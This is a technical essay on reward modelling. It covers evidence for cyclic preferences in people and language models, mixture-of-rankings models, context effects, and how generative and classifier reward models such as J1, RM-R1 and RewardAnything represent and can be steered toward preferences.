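Even a large lead on these benchmarks wouldn't be evidence of cycles. Each question has a fixed set of right answers, and a Bradley-Terry model can get full marks by scoring them above the wrong ones. If GPM or HRC does better, training must have produced a better ranking. The extra numbers might account for comparisons in the training data that conflict with a single score, or a larger head might be easier to train, but we can't tell which from the benchmark results.

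For the same reason, a small lead doesn't show that cycles are rare. To measure the advantage of representing cycles, a benchmark would need sets of three answers in which the same people compared all three pairs under the same criterion.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

The best-known evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between gambles from a series. Each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning than the last but a slightly smaller prize. Between neighbouring gambles, some people ignored the small difference in chances and took the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference was too large to ignore, and they took the better chance. The curious adult follows the same kind of rule, with detail in place of the prize and difficulty in place of the chance of winning.

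Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged this kind of evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Someone who is unsure might rank the gambles differently on different occasions, so their choices could form a cycle when added together even if their ranking was consistent at every moment. The paper found that nearly all participants' choices could have come from such a mixture of rankings.

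The limit on mixtures gives a way to test between the two accounts. A cycle in which each preference holds 60% of the time could come from changing rankings, because the three probabilities add up to 1.8, which is within the limit. An 80% cycle could not, because its probabilities add up to 2.4. Tversky's work gives a plausible reason for cycles, but the later analysis suggests that strong cycles within one person are unusual, even with gambles designed to produce them. Neither study used long written answers, where differences are harder to compare and people might rely more on rules like the adult's.

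It also matters which kind of inconsistency a study measures. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three standard conditions. Each applies when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time:

- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as in the more one-sided of the other two comparisons.
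- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as in the less one-sided of the two.
- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least half the time.

The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition. Only a failure of the weak condition rules out an overall ranking. In Xing's example, annotators preferred A to B 60% of the time, B to C 88% and A to C 60%. These rates fail the strong condition, because the 60% for A over C is less than the 88% for B over C, but they satisfy the other two conditions.

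Bakshi and colleagues found that models built to represent cycles barely improved predictions on Chatbot Arena data. The data pool many voters and prompts, which could hide a cycle that affects only some of them, but the result gives no reason to expect that cycles are common in ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers.

### Do language models have cyclic preferences?

Language models' own choices are easier to study, because a researcher can ask the same question many times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. Two tasks called for judgement about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, the latter based on the Moral Machine experiment. The other two were factual questions about which of two US cities is larger and which of two isotopes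 has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. In Xing's example, the shortfall would be 28 percentage points, the difference between 88% and 60%. They averaged the shortfall over all sets of three items, counting sets without one as 0.

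Even a model with a single ranking would show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a rising curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability of winning. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared the results with the real choices. Because the curve can have any rising shape, the test isn't limited to the Bradley-Terry formula.

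The real shortfall was larger than expected in nearly all cases, and it stayed larger when the researchers held the instructions and the order fixed. The excess was typically 1 to 9 percentage points. It was largest for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, at 9.2 points, and almost zero for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

These results rule out a single score per item with the same kind of random noise in every comparison, but not a single ranking, because the test uses the strong condition. A model could have a consistent ranking but choose more randomly between items that are hard to compare, as in Xing's account of human attention. But Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

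### A mixture of rankings as an explanation

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and that each choice follows one of them. Their statistical model has up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores θ_k, and gives

P(A preferred to B) = Σ π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_k(A) − θ_k(B))].

Here π_k is the share of choices that follow ranking k, and α_k is the chance of a coin flip instead. Christiano and colleagues' early model of human feedback includes similar random responses.

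The researchers measured the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Several models also needed more than one ranking for the factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. This looks like confusion about Denver, since a city's population doesn't depend on values.

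The researchers checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the choices on them. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But they compared the mixture only with single rankings, not with a model such as GPM that can represent a cycle directly, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

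Results for some models also suggest that the mixture isn't a complete explanation. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 7.7 points, yet its fitted mixture contained only one ranking. Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas had an excess of 3.3 points, and its mixture also contained only one ranking. Either the fitting missed some rankings, or these inconsistencies have another cause. Chawla and colleagues note that errors correlated between comparisons could look like several rankings. A direct check would be to look for cycles whose three probabilities add up to more than 2.

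They also applied the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine experiment, which produced three rankings. The first, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, gave priority to law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third had the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking was similar to the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

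The human votes came from many people, so the three rankings may describe groups who disagree, which would make this a case of hidden context. But the language models' choices came from one model at a time. If a developer uses a language model as a judge, repeating a comparison may therefore give a verdict based on a different ranking each time, and averaging the verdicts would give a mixture that matches no single ranking.

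### When a third answer changes the choice

GPM, HRC and pairwise preference models all give one probability for each pair of answers, so none of them can represent a preference between P and T that changes when a third answer is available. Tversky and Simonson reviewed this effect in 1993.

Suppose readers who see only P and T split evenly between them. A developer then adds T2, which covers the same material as T but less clearly. Hardly anyone chooses T2, but next to it T looks well written, and some readers switch from P to T. A pairwise model has to predict an even split between P and T whether or not T2 is shown.

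*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) describes a model for such effects. Each answer in a set raises or lowers the appeal of every other answer. The probability of choosing an answer is proportional to e^total, where total is the sum of the other answers' effects on it. When answers are compared two at a time, the model can produce any set of pairwise probabilities, including cycles. Adding T2 to a choice between T and P shifts the log-odds between them by the difference between T2's effects on T and on P.

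For example, suppose P and T both have totals of 0 when they are the only two answers, so readers choose each 50% of the time. If adding T2, a worse answer with a total of −2, raises T's total by 1 and leaves P's unchanged, readers choose T about 71% of the time, P 26% and T2 3.5%.

A mixture of readers with fixed rankings can't produce that rise in T's share, because adding an answer never makes T the favourite of someone who ranked P higher. It can only take readers away from T. A change in the ratio between P and T would be weaker evidence of context dependence, because T2 might take readers from T and leave P's share unchanged.

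A reward model could represent these effects only if it read the whole set of answers and its training data showed the same two answers in different sets. Developers may not want to reproduce the effects, though. A chatbot user usually receives one answer, so a preference for T that exists only because T2 was beside it may not mean that T is more useful to them.

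## What can a generative reward model represent?

Some generative reward models read a whole set of answers at once, so they could represent how a third answer affects the choice between two others. Other models read only one or two answers at a time. Which preferences a model can represent depends largely on how many answers it reads together, and less on whether it writes out its reasoning.

### A probability over written verdicts

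A generative reward model, or judge, writes its judgement one token at a time and gives each token a probability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, define the probability of a whole judgement as the product of these token probabilities. A judgement usually contains some reasoning, z, and a verdict, v, which may be a word, a letter, a score or a ranking. Adding up all the judgements that reach the same verdict gives

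P(v | x, c, answers) = Σ_z P(z | x, c, answers) · P(v | x, c, answers, z),

where x is the prompt and c is a criterion, such as "Prefer the explanation that a child could follow". Some judges receive no criterion. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible reasoning, so developers sample one or more judgements and average them or take a vote. A judge that writes no reasoning gives the verdict's probability directly in a single run.

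When the context is stated as a criterion, a generative judge can prefer the plain explanation P under one criterion and the technical explanation T under another. A classifier can do the same if its input includes the criterion.

### One answer, two answers or a list

A pointwise judge reads one answer at a time. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one that scores each answer from 0 to 10. An answer's score can vary between samples, but its average over many samples settles on one number. For any fixed criterion, these averages rank the answers, however long the judge's reasoning, so a pointwise judge can't represent the curious adult's cycle.

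Comparing whole distributions of scores instead of averages could produce weak cycles, as in the earlier example where A scores 2, 4 or 9. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that such comparisons produced negligible intransitivity in practice.

A pairwise judge reads two answers and names the better one, so it can produce cycles, as a pairwise preference model can. It can also apply the adult's own rule as written, choosing the more detailed answer unless it is much harder to follow. A pointwise judge can't apply this rule because it sees only one answer.

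A listwise judge reads all the answers and scores or ranks them together. Its ranking of one list can't contain a cycle, but the order of P and T can change with the rest of the list. It could represent readers who switch from P to T when the worse technical answer T2 appears beside them. This is a drawback if nobody wants that effect, because an answer's reward may then depend on which other answers the policy generated.

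*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its model, DeepSeek-GRM, "pointwise" because it gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10. The word is also used for models that score each answer without seeing the others. DeepSeek-GRM reads all the answers before it scores any of them, so each score can depend on the others. If it read the adult's three answers two at a time, it could reproduce the cycle.

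A listwise judge also needs only one run, though a longer one, to score a whole list.

### Contradictions when the order is swapped

Like other pairwise models, a pairwise judge can change its verdict when the answers swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs from tasks with checkable answers. Their pointwise judge can't contradict itself in this way, but it can give two answers the same score. The table shows both kinds of failure:

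| Judge | Answers read together | Correct in both orders | Reversed or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no judge training | Two | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| J1 8B, trained on both orders | Two | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1 8B, rewarded for consistency | Two | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| J1 8B | One | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| J1 70B, trained on both orders | Two | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| J1 70B | One | 65.0% | 13.7% |

Training on both orders made almost no difference, since a version trained on one random order per pair reversed 36.7% of its verdicts. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders did help.

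The pointwise judges' advantage is smaller than it looks. The 8B pointwise judge would get about 58.5% right if a coin flip settled each tie, and the 8B pairwise judge trained on both orders averages 58.8% over the two orders. They are about equally accurate, but the pairwise judge often chooses a response based on its position when it is uncertain.

Several studies have found cycles in the verdicts of pairwise judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse with weaker judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more intransitivity with GPT-3.5 Turbo than with GPT-4 Turbo. It also found that GPT-4 Turbo generally became less transitive as the models it compared got closer in quality. Both patterns suggest that most of these cycles are mistakes and don't reflect cycles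 in people's preferences.

Written reasoning doesn't necessarily remove intransitive judgments. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that pairwise judges were more accurate but less transitive when they reasoned first. This may be because a judge can base its reasoning on a different quality for each pair.

### What training rewards

The simplest way to train a generative judge is to have it predict the correct verdict as the next token. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a judge this way on mathematics and string-manipulation problems. The input is a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and training raises the probability of the right word. The solution's score is the probability of "Yes".

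In a second version, the judge writes out a check of the solution before answering. It is trained to reproduce example checks word by word, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 sampled checks. For the grade-school mathematics problems, a language model with access to a reference solution wrote the example checks, and the researchers kept those that reached the right verdict. Both versions judge only correctness, so the judge learns nothing from this training about preferences that change with the reader.

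Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained a pairwise judge on its own reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B compare pairs of answers from UltraFeedback under a generic judging prompt, then sorted its judgements by whether the verdict matched the dataset's label. They trained one version to imitate the correct judgements and another on pairs of correct and incorrect judgements, with a loss that makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one.

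On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the imitating judge scored 67.4%, about the same as before training. The judge trained on contrasting judgements scored 73.9%, which matched a Bradley-Terry model. A third version, trained to imitate reasoning that a model had written after seeing the right label, did equally well on UltraFeedback but worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. It apparently didn't learn how to judge unfamiliar data from reasoning written to justify a known verdict.

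Three reward models from 2025 use reinforcement learning instead. All three use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the judge writes several judgements of the same input and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards are simple:

- **DeepSeek-GRM** earns 1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. With a single answer, the score must equal the label.
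- **RM-R1** earns 1 for naming the preferred answer and −1 for naming the other.
- **J1** earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The pointwise version learns from the same pairs and earns 1 if its two separate scores put the answers in the right order.

None of these rewards depends on the quality of the reasoning, so a judge gets the same reward for picking the right answer whether its reason is good or bad. What the judge learns about context therefore depends on its training pairs. Most of J1's 22,000 pairs come from chat prompts. For these, a language model produced the worse answer by altering the prompt and answering the altered version. J1 receives no written criterion, but if the original prompt named a medical student and the altered one a child, the pair would teach it to take the reader into account.

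### Criteria that the judge writes itself

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 generate their own criteria. RM-R1 first classifies each task as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat task, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the answers on each one.

If the prompt is "How do vaccines work?" and nothing identifies the reader, the judge has to guess what matters. It may write criteria suited to a child in one sample and to a student in the next. If its choice of criteria depends only on the prompt, its preference probability is a mixture:

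P(A preferred to B) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(A preferred to B | c).

This has the same form and the same limit as MiCRo's average over heads. If each criterion gives a consistent ranking, it cannot represent the adult's 80% cycle. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 avoid this limit because they read the answers before writing their criteria. They could emphasise detail when comparing M with P and ease of reading when comparing P with T. They could also choose whichever criterion favours an answer they were already likely to score higher.

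The way developers combine the samples can change the result. Suppose a judge writes criteria for a child 60% of the time, under which P scores 7 and T scores 5, and criteria for a student 40% of the time, under which P scores 2 and T scores 9. P wins a majority vote. But DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores, so T wins with an average of 6.6 against 5.0. Win rates and average utility differ in the same way when annotators disagree. Neither voting nor adding up scores reveals who the actual reader is.

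Self-written criteria don't always improve accuracy. Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles for difficult chat questions from RewardBench. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with a filtered set. Gemma 2 27B improved more, from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. But the filter kept principles whose scores had agreed with the correct labels, so the filtered principles may reveal which answer was right. The filtered results show how much good criteria could help, but the filter can't be used on new questions because they have no labels.

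Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object in *RLBFF* that users can't substitute their own criteria for the ones that DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 generate. A developer can say in the prompt that the reader is a medical student, but neither model is trained to follow a criterion that someone else supplies.

### RewardAnything

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a judge to do that. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer. One favours concise language without jargon, which suits P, and another favours detail with examples. They used 150 principles for training and kept the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

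RABench pairs principles with prompts. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the principle, and four judge models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored the answers from 1 to 5 and ranked them. An algorithm searched for the longest sequence of answers whose order enough judges agreed on, such as three of the four. The published version of the algorithm puts any remaining answers at the bottom of the ranking, so an answer can end up near the bottom because the judges disagreed about it.

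Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept it only if both considered it valid. The two agreed 89% of the time. The finished benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

RewardAnything is a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B that reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, then writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. It was trained with GRPO on about 4,000 lists, labelled the same way as RABench but without the human check. Accuracy makes up 85% of the reward and format the other 15%. The accuracy part penalises the model more for swapping two answers with very different scores than for swapping two with similar scores. It also gives partial credit for scores close to the labels.

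The format part includes a reward for scores that agree with the ranking, but the trained model's scores and ranking sometimes disagree. In one published example, a user asks how to steal a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. RewardAnything gives a serious refusal a score of 1 and an answer that lists tools for the theft a score of 2, yet it ranks the refusal higher.

The results on RABench, measured as the share of pairs in the right order, were:

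| Family | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Skywork-Reward 8B | 63.0% |
| Classifier | GRM 3B | 64.8% |
| Classifier | FsfairX | 71.4% |
| General language model | GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% |
| General language model | Qwen3 8B | 71.3% |
| General language model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| General language model | DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| General language model | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| Trained on principles | RewardAnything 8B | 81.9% |

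RewardAnything scored more than 10 points above its starting model on RABench and nearly matched GPT-4.1, using principles it hadn't seen in training. But four language models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped to label RABench, and RewardAnything learned from labels produced by the same process. The human checkers could only accept or reject a proposed ranking, so the benchmark leaves out cases where people would have ranked the answers differently from the language models. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with those four models.

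A model can also do fairly well on RABench without reading the principle. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy was still 67.4%. Every answer in a list was an attempt to follow the same principle, and a model that writes better answers in general probably follows principles better too. This makes 67.4% a better baseline for RABench than the 50% that applies to paired reversals. The principles add about 14.5 points above it.

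Learning from pairs instead of lists also reduced accuracy, to 73.2%. Imitating the labelled judgements instead of using GRPO reduced it to 62.3%, lower than the untrained Qwen3 8B. The judge that Mahan and colleagues trained by imitation also failed to improve, so copying correct judgements seems to be a weak way to train a judge.

Yu and colleagues also tested how the wording of a principle affects the judge, using the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a short correct answer with a longer, well-formatted but wrong one. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when the principle mentioned only accuracy and 81.6% when it put accuracy ahead of length. It scored notably lower when the principle gave length and accuracy equal importance, and Yu and colleagues concluded that vague priorities confuse the judge. But RM-Bench always counts the accurate answer as the right one. If length matters as much as accuracy,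 a short correct answer and a long wrong one are about equally good. A judge that followed this principle faithfully would therefore also score lower, so the drop is at least partly evidence that RewardAnything can be steered.

Two of RewardAnything's results look weaker in Wang, Zeng and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues reported an overall score of 86.4% on RM-Bench, which would have been the highest at the time. The correct formula averages the four domains and gives 83.1%, slightly below the largest RM-R1 model's 83.9%. On JudgeBench, another set of pairs with a known correct answer, RewardAnything picked the right answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 62.6% of pairs. It therefore changed its verdict with the order on about 17% of pairs, usually in favour of the first answer.

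### Rubrics in 2026

Most of the newer work uses rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), these methods differ mainly in whether the criteria come from people, another model or the judge itself.

Two methods train one model to write the rubric and another to apply it. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the first model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge uses it to compare two answers. Both models learn from whether the final choice matches the label. *CDRRM* (2026) instead trains the rubric writer to imitate a stronger model's rubrics, and trains the judge to write a justification based on the rubric before it chooses. Because the two steps are separate, developers can insert their own rubric.

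*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge to apply a rubric given as input. Several leading language models assess each answer on every criterion, and the judge earns a reward for matching their median assessment. The judge's written reasoning doesn't affect the reward. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that carry out long data-science tasks. This judge also receives a rubric as input but can revise it.

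Rubric scores often have the same form as a multi-head model's. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y),

where s is the answer's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. ArmoRM also adds up weighted scores, but it has 19 fixed objectives, while a rubric can include any criterion that someone can put into words. A developer could add "A ten-year-old could follow this" without training a new head. Applied to one answer at a time, though, a fixed rubric still gives a single score.

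### Does generating text add expressive power?

Mahan and colleagues describe their method as "strictly more general" than the Bradley-Terry model. Their judge is more general because it reads two answers together. A pairwise preference model that generates no text can represent the same probabilities. Similarly, a pointwise judge's average score depends only on the prompt, the criterion and the answer, so a large enough classifier with the same input could compute it directly.

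For a judge that answers with a single word, the equivalence is nearly exact. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, the dot product of the last hidden state h and a vector u for that token. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are therefore

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h.

This is the formula for a classifier reward model, w · h, with w equal to the difference between the token vectors for "Yes" and "No". A classifier's head usually starts with random weights, whereas these vectors already have a meaning from earlier training. The judge's input also includes the question about the criterion. Developers could give a classifier both advantages.

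Wang, Zeng and colleagues built a judge of this kind from Llama 3.3 70B. To get training data, they had a language model extract principles from people's written feedback on answers, together with whether each answer satisfied them. This produced 1,414 distinct principles, such as clarity or accuracy of information. The judge reads one answer and one principle, and its score is the log-odds of "Yes". They also trained a version that reasons before it answers, based on Qwen3 32B, and compared both with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers:

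| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | One word | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% | 83.8% |

Reasoning helped on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness. It hurt on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs that the researchers built to test qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. They suggest that earlier training makes reasoning models give too much weight to correctness. The two judges started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But the results show that a judge can use a stated principle without writing out any reasoning. The one-word judge takes less than a tenth of a second per task, compared with more than ten seconds for the reasoning judge.

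The Bradley-Terry model scores 89.5% on PrincipleBench even though it can't take a principle as input, because an answer that is clearer or less repetitive is usually better overall. PrincipleBench therefore depends little on the stated principle.

Reasoning can still help a network of limited size. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation before the verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues describe a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, but a proposed solution counts only $10 for the two together. A classifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative judge calculated that the services should cost $20 before the discount and gave the solution a score of 0.0015. Reasoning might also help with a complicated criterion, such as one with several exceptions.

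The evidence that judges need reasoning to follow a principle is less clear. RewardAnything's accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 73.9% when Yu and colleagues turned its reasoning off. But the model had learned to reason before answering, and one trained to answer directly might come much closer to 81.9%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that answer directly with judges that reason first, but it trains the first group by imitation and the second with GRPO. As the paper acknowledges, the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

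A different finding can look like evidence against generative judges. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much more likely it has become under a trained language model than under the original one:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the original and β is a constant. The researchers trained implicit models and classifiers to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the classifiers remained perfect, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. Raising an answer's score in an implicit model means raising the probability of its particular words, which can lower the score of an answer that makes the same point in other words.

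Razin and colleagues also showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them, which rules out the need to learn both as the reason these models do badly. They trained an implicit model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. It classified 99.3% of test cases correctly but couldn't produce a single correct route.

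A generative judge produces a verdict about an answer, and its score doesn't depend on how likely the judge would be to write that answer itself. Razin and colleagues tested judges that use the probability of "Yes" and found that their main conclusions about classifiers also held for these judges, as expected from the formula for one-word verdicts.

The main practical advantage of a generative judge may be what it knows before any reward training. A language model that can follow instructions has some idea how to apply a criterion like "Prefer the explanation that a child could follow", whereas a classifier with a new head has to learn from preference data how the criterion should affect its score. Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier shows that suitable data can teach this, and RewardAnything's improvement over Qwen3 8B shows that generative judges also benefit from such data.

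## Why do fixed classifiers struggle to be steered?

Once training ends, a classifier reward model's weights stay fixed, so a developer can steer it only by changing its input. Adding "The reader is a medical student" will nearly always change its scores, but it can do so without changing which responses the model prefers. Ordinary preference data do little to train a classifier to change its preferences based on such context.

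### Which part of the score can steer

For a prompt x, a stated context z and an answer y, we can split any score into three parts:

r(x, z, y) = a(x, z) + b(x, y) + c(x, z, y).

Part a is the same for every answer, and b is the same in every context. Part c is what remains, which is how much this context helps or hurts this particular answer. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores:

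r(x, z, A) − r(x, z, B) = [b(x, A) − b(x, B)] + [c(x, z, A) − c(x, z, B)].

Part a cancels, and the gap in b doesn't depend on the context. Only c can change a preference.

Suppose two classifiers score the plain explanation of vaccines, P, and the technical one, T, for two readers:

| Answer | Classifier 1, parent | Classifier 1, student | Classifier 2, parent | Classifier 2, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
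| P (plain) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| T (technical) | 2.0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Both classifiers lower P's score by 2.4 when the reader changes from a parent to a student. Classifier 1 lowers T's score by the same amount, so it still prefers P with 73% probability. The reader affects its scores only through a. Classifier 2 lowers T's score by only 0.4, so its preference switches to T. A test of whether a classifier uses context should therefore measure the change in the gap between two answers' scores, since a large change in one answer's score may leave the preference unchanged.

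A classifier can also have a c that favours the right answer but is too small to change the ranking. If b favours P by 2 points, c must favour T by more than 2 points for the student to get the technical answer.

### Why training can leave that part at zero

If the training data specify the reader but the same answer wins for every reader, part b can account for all the labels, and c can stay at zero without increasing the loss. The same is true if each pair of answers appears in only one context, because the network can fit each label from the answers alone.

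Ignoring the context raises the training loss much more when the context reverses a preference than when it changes only the preference's strength. Suppose P wins 90% of the time with parents and 70% with other adults, and the two groups are equally common. A model with c at zero predicts 80% for both. Its average loss is only 0.03 above the minimum, and it still picks the more popular answer every time. If parents instead prefer P 80% of the time and students prefer T 80% of the time, the same model predicts 50% for both. Its loss is 0.19 above the minimum, about six times as much, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

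A reward model can also learn to ignore the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both answers in an ordinary training pair respond to the same prompt, so the data never show how those answers would compare under a different one. If 80% of the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by comparing lengths without using the prompt. They also prove that when a feature such as length is perfectly correlated with quality, the labels can't show which of the two determines the preference.

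Their remedy is to add comparisons with answers borrowed from other prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers tie. An explanation of vaccines therefore beats advice about tax when the prompt is about vaccines but loses when it is about tax, so the preference reverses with the context, which here is the prompt. The extra comparisons raised a pairwise preference model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. But they mainly teach a model to prefer answers on the right topic, and P and T are both about vaccines.

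*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal to the Bradley-Terry loss instead. Lu, Yang and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, and use the error to measure how far the answer strays from what the prompt asked. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The error was lower for an original answer than for a restyled copy in up to 87.7% of cases, but it distinguished chosen from rejected answers no better than chance. It therefore seems to measure whether an answer keeps to the request, which is unlikely to determine which of two relevant answers suits a reader.

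The prompt can have little effect on how a reward model ranks solutions to mathematics problems. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from a reward model's input, leaving only the worked solution, and used the model to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single unselected solution.

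The model made some use of the question, since changing the numbers in it affected the scores more than deleting it did. A worked solution usually repeats the important facts of the problem, so the model may be able to judge the solution without seeing the question. These models predict whether a solution is correct and aren't trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the result is only an analogy for preferences. But it shows that a model can be accurate on a benchmark while making little use of the prompt.

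### A single output direction

A classifier's head adds a further restriction. The score is w · h(x, z, y), where h is the last hidden state and w is the same in every context. The gap between two answers is therefore

w · [h(x, z, A) − h(x, z, B)].

The context can reverse this gap only if the backbone changes the difference between the two hidden states. The head is fixed, so it can't give more weight to plainness for one reader and to depth for another, as ArmoRM's gate can, or use separate weights for each user.

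Razin and colleagues analysed what a training step does to the score of a new answer when the hidden states stay fixed. The step moves w towards the chosen answer's hidden state and away from the rejected one's. The new answer's score therefore changes in proportion to

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)].

Whether what the model learns about one answer carries over to another thus depends on how the backbone represents the two. Razin and colleagues found in experiments that this also held when training changed the whole network.

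If the backbone represents the reader and the answer separately, the head can't learn which answer suits which reader. Suppose each hidden state is just the sum of a vector for the reader and a vector for the answer. When a parent chooses P over T, training moves w in the direction of P's vector minus T's. When a student chooses T over P, training moves w the opposite way. If the steps are equally large, they cancel, and the head learns nothing from the two choices. For a single direction to capture both preferences, the hidden state must already contain something like "this answer suits this reader".

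Like a classifier, a generative judge that answers "Yes" or "No" is restricted to a fixed output direction. How well a classifier responds to stated context has to be measured.

### Separating the context from the judgement

Pitis and colleagues did the main early study of this question in 2024. They split scoring into two steps, identifying which context applies and then judging the answers within it, and derived a limit on the total error.

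Let Δ_z be the true difference in utility between two answers in context z, and let p_z be the probability that this context applies. The model's estimates of them are D_z and q_z. If both the true utility and the model's score are averages over contexts, then

error ≤ Σ p_z · |Δ_z − D_z| + Σ |D_z| · |p_z − q_z|.

The left-hand sum is the error from scoring the answers wrongly within each context, and the right-hand sum is the error from assigning the wrong probabilities to the contexts. Suppose 80% of readers are parents, for whom P is better by 2, and 20% are students, for whom T is better by 2. On average, P is better by 1.2. A model estimates that P leads by 1.5 for parents and T leads by 2 for students, but it gives the two kinds of reader equal probability. It therefore puts T ahead by 0.25, an error of 1.45. Of this, 0.40 comes from the scores and 1.05 from the mix of readers. Naming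 the reader in the input would remove the error from the mix.

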